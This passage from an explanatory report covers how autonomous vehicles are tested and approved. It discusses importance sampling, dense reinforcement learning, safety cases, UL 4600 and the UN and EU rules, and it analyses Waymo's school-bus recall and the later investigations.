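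A poor choice of q can also make the estimate unreliable. If the program never draws a situation that does occur, failures in that situation are missing from the result. If it draws an ordinary situation a tenth as often as the traffic model does, each failure there has a weight of 10, as much as 5,000 of the pedestrian collisions above, so the estimate jumps whenever one turns up. A common safeguard is to draw half of the scenarios from the traffic model. Then q is never less than half of p, so no weight can exceed 2.

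Results from the evolutionary searches can't go directly into this formula, because the searches adapt as they run and nobody knows the probability with which they reached a given scenario. But the results can help the tester choose q. If a search finds that the car fails when a van hides the pedestrian, the next q can include more vans.

### Dense reinforcement learning

When traffic develops over many moments, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each moment, and this product can become extreme. Suppose another car cuts in with a probability of 0.001 at each moment in real traffic and 0.1 in the test. A moment with a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.01, and a moment without one multiplies it by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. After 50 moments without a cut-in, the weight is about 185. The test program should therefore change the probabilities only at the few moments that matter.

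In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated road users to find those moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because almost every recorded step is uneventful and the few informative ones get lost. The researchers therefore removed the steps that had no bearing on safety from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The trained agents follow the traffic model most of the time and occasionally choose a hostile manoeuvre, with a raised probability. Because that probability is known, the researchers can still compute the weights.

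They tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They report that the method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times less testing than ordinary driving to reach the same estimate. At a factor of 1,000, the 2,500 hours in the table would fall to 2.5 hours. The comparison takes the traffic model as given, and a team has to collect data for that model and train the agents before the method saves any testing time.

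Later work from the same group partly addresses the traffic model. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic on recordings and checked that it reproduced real vehicles' ordinary speeds and gaps, as well as their rates of crashes and near-crashes. This is difficult to check because dangerous events are so rare that even large datasets contain few of them (Liu and Feng, 2024, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*). The values of p are therefore least certain in the situations that contribute most to the estimate.

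Simulator errors also matter more. More than half of the dangerous-looking events that Cui and colleagues examined from the group's simulator, TeraSim, were artefacts. An estimate that counted those artefacts as crashes would be wrong even if its weights were perfect.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until measurements or analysis can support each one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a safety case for a very small domain.

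A claim might be that, in daylight on certain roads, the car hits a pedestrian on fewer than one drive in 10,000. The evidence could be 30,000 simulated drives without a collision. That evidence supports the claim only if several other things are true:

- the drives match the traffic on those roads;
- the simulator is accurate enough for this purpose;
- the oracle would have noticed a collision;
- the software in the test is the software in the car.

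Each of these needs its own evidence. The last is the easiest to check but also the easiest to invalidate, because it has to be checked again after every update.

A confirmed failure found by a search contradicts the claim that the system always meets the requirement. The developers then have to repair the fault, show that the failure is rare enough to accept, or narrow the conditions of use. In 2026, Waymo found that its software might let a vehicle enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. All of its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, but a safety case can cite it along with the method, the number of runs and what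 the search could change.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the whole system, including machine learning, maintenance and interaction with people, and an independent assessment of that case. The case has to address long lists of hazards and pitfalls. The standard doesn't specify test scenarios, a number of test miles or an acceptable rate of harm, so a developer can follow it and still set a weak target, which the assessor and the public then have to judge.

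UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use. One indicator for a robotaxi could be the number of times, per hundred school buses it meets, that it moves off while the bus still has its stop arm out.

### Type approval

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a global technical regulation for countries outside the type-approval agreement,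 including the United States.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-road trials. Simulation can't replace the other two, and its results count as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator meets credibility criteria. Auditors also examine how manufacturers manage safety, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report on them after launch.

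Japan's representative explained, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but developers could tune a network to a published list of scenarios. The value of a safety case depends heavily on whether the authority has the staff and access to challenge the manufacturer's argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft guidance document, explains how to assess simulators but adds no obligations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

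Regulation No. 185 seems more likely to enter into force in early 2027 than about a month after its adoption, which is when UN News expected the rules to take effect. Countries in the type-approval agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already allowed approval of fully automated vehicles, though as adopted in 2022 it applied only to small series. In March 2025, the European Commission announced plans to widen its scope. The regulation accepts simulation results if the manufacturer documents the limits of its models, checks the code and compares the results with physical tests. It also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 vehicles.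 Sifakis wants failure rates near 10⁻⁸ per hour for safety-critical tasks, which would take ten times as long to demonstrate, and thinks AI components cannot currently achieve them. Rates this low can only be supported by an argument that combines many kinds of evidence.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for features such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA acts mostly afterwards, by demanding information, opening investigations and overseeing recalls. American documents can therefore give a detailed account of what went wrong after a release, but they contain little about how companies test beforehand.

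### The Waymo school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and must stay stopped until the bus stops signaling. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account and covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The requirement to avoid blocking the bus had overridden the more important requirement to stay stopped for it. The remedy reversed that priority.

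The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's on-road monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo deployed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The recall report shows that Waymo's tests before the August release didn't prevent the fault from reaching public roads, but it doesn't describe those tests or explain why. Perhaps no test included a school bus that stood still for long enough, or the simulated buses didn't trigger the new predictions, or the oracle checked only whether the car stopped and not whether it stayed stopped. The fault also came from a change to software that isn't specific to school buses, so engineers who retested only what they had meant to change could easily have missed it.

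The evidence about the repair is less favourable to Waymo. On 20 November, the school district of Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. The updates did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five violations may have involved cars that still had the old version.

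That explanation doesn't account for later cases. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The inquiry is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed.

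At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the probable cause. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly can't produce this failure. For a requirement like this one, the system under test includes the remote assistants and what they see on their screens.

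A competent driver, the standard in the UN rules, would have waited for the bus. Five human drivers passed it, so Waymo's record at school buses might look acceptable if the standard were an average driver instead.

None of these documents gives a failure rate. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, and for all related tests and simulations. Austin's count averages 1.5 violations a week, which would be a failure rate of 0.15% if Waymo's cars there met 1,000 stopped buses a week, or 1.5% if they met 100. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), even the total number of incidents is not public, because NHTSA's filing marks it as confidential.

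The denominator also matters for judging the tests. If the cars failed at one stopped bus in 1,000, then 1,000 representative simulated encounters would have had a 37% chance of showing no failure, and a team would have needed 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they failed at one in 70, about 200 encounters would have given the team roughly the same chance, and missing the fault would be much harder to excuse.

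Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, a period of roughly 20 school weeks excluding the summer holidays. If violations reliably led to citations and the cars met as many school buses as before, the rule of three would put the current rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate Austin counted in 2025. Both conditions are doubtful, because someone must record a violation and decide to act on it before a citation is issued, and the public documents don't show how much Waymo now drives near schools when buses run.
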